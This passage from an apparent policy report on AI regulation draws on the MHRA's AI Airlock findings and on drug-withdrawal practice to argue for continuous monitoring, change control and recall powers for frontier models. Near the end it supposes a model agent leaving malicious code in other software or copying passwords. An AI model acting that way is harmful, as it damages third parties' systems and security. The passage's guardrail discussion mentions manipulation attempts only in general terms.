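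Small changes can also add up. Each feature of an AI assistant from Numan, a weight-loss treatment company, looked low risk on its own. When workshop participants considered the features together, including long-term memory and the use of patients' test results, many began to see the assistant as a medical device. The MHRA concluded that companies should periodically review the whole product as well as each addition.

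Pass marks were also difficult to set. Eye2Gene helps to identify rare inherited eye diseases. It is hard to tell whether its accuracy has fallen, because there are few patients and genetic tests are often inconclusive. With a large dataset, by contrast, statisticians can detect a drop too small to affect anyone's care. An average can also hide poor results for one group, such as patients with darker skin.

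The clearest measurements came from TORTUS, a tool that listens to consultations and writes the doctor's notes. Testers detected output beyond the tool's intended purpose in about 39 per cent of real notes without active guardrails and 20 per cent with them. A guardrail against users trying to manipulate the system worked well in simulated tests but made no significant difference in real use, because doctors were not trying to manipulate it.

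TORTUS also scored 0.989 for precision in real use, and workshop participants thought this reliability could lead doctors to check its notes less carefully. A plan that counts a human check as a safeguard should therefore include a way to measure whether people still do it properly, such as recording how long they spend on each note.

This evidence has limits. Four of the seven products, including DeepX AI and Eye2Gene, were studied only in simulations. Of the three products studied for change control, only Safe Summarisation was tried in more than one setting. The companies examined their own products, and no plan was tested over years of updates. UK device law also had no formal provision for these plans. The MHRA (2026) published draft device regulations in May, and its Airlock report says the regulations would introduce such plans, except for the lowest-risk devices and general laboratory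 diagnostics.

### The case against one-off approval

According to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026), 73 per cent of the 761 people and organisations that answered the National Commission's call for evidence disagreed that the existing rules for AI in healthcare were sufficient. They chose to respond, so they may not represent everyone who uses or builds healthcare AI.

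In September 2026 the Commission recommended replacing a single approval of AI devices with continuous monitoring throughout their working life. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who chaired its technology group, said in the MHRA's announcement that generative AI can behave differently in different circumstances and can change after its first use. He said regulators therefore could not rely on "a single point of approval and assume the job is done". The Commission also wanted the MHRA to have stronger enforcement powers and the public to be able to look up safety incidents by device.

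According to Burges Salmon, when the government accepted all 44 recommendations in October, the MHRA promised draft guidance on change control plans by December and made stronger monitoring after approval one of its ten priorities. The MHRA will also explore voluntary "master files", in which the maker of a general-purpose model could document the model for use in medical products.

The recommendations cover only healthcare, but much of the Commission's reasoning also applies to frontier models, which developers update often and people use in ways that nobody tested. Some of the medical products run on general-purpose models made by other companies, and companies in the Airlock said that such a model could alter their product's behaviour without it being clear when the change happened. A licence for a frontier model would therefore need to require the developer to tell businesses that build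 on the model about each new version.

The comparison is weakest where someone is trying to cause harm. A medical device has a stated purpose, and most of its users want it to work properly. TORTUS's guardrail against manipulation made little difference because nobody was attacking the system. A frontier model might also go months without a serious attack on its filters. That would be no reason to remove them, because one successful attack could matter more than millions of ordinary uses.

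Monitoring also comes after release, which may be too late to prevent serious harm. A hospital can limit the harm from an AI tool that has begun to miss cancers by noticing the problem and stopping its use. But if a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the first sign may be an outbreak. The Airlock report treats evidence from before release as the foundation and monitoring as an addition. An AI regulator should do the same for dangers of this size.

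### Withdrawing a product

The licensing authority can vary, suspend or revoke a medicine's licence if it thinks the product is harmful, doesn't work, or has risks that outweigh its benefits. It can also do so if the company broke a condition of the licence or gave false information. It must normally hear from the company and the Commission on Human Medicines first, but it can suspend a licence immediately in an urgent case.

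Taking away a licence stops new sales, but pharmacies may still have the drug on their shelves, so the authority can require the company to recall it. In March 2023 the MHRA withdrew cough medicines containing pholcodine because people who had taken the drug in the previous year were more likely to have a severe allergic reaction to muscle relaxants used in surgery. It told pharmacies to return their stock. The recall couldn't help people who had already taken the drug, so the MHRA also asked anaesthetists to check whether patients had used it.

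A developer can withdraw a hosted model faster than any company can recall a drug. When American export controls led Anthropic to shut down its Fable and Mythos models, customers lost access without a physical recall. A regulator could also order something less drastic, such as switching off a tool, limiting the model to certain customers or restoring the previous version, much as age advice limited the use of AstraZeneca's vaccine without withdrawing it. Developers should have to keep the last approved version ready so that it can be restored.

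Switching the model off would not undo what it had already done. An agent might have left malicious code in someone else's software, or copied passwords that a criminal could still use. The developer should have to search its records for affected organisations and warn them, as the MHRA warned anaesthetists about pholcodine.

Published weights cannot be recalled in this way. A company that recovers 99 per cent of a bad batch of tablets removes about 99 per cent of the danger. But if 10,000 people have downloaded Alder and the regulator somehow gets 99 per cent of them to delete it, 100 copies remain, and anyone who has one can make more.

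Ordering British websites to remove the file would reduce only casual use. The most useful response would be to tell possible victims, such as hospitals, banks and software companies, what the model can do and which flaws to repair first.
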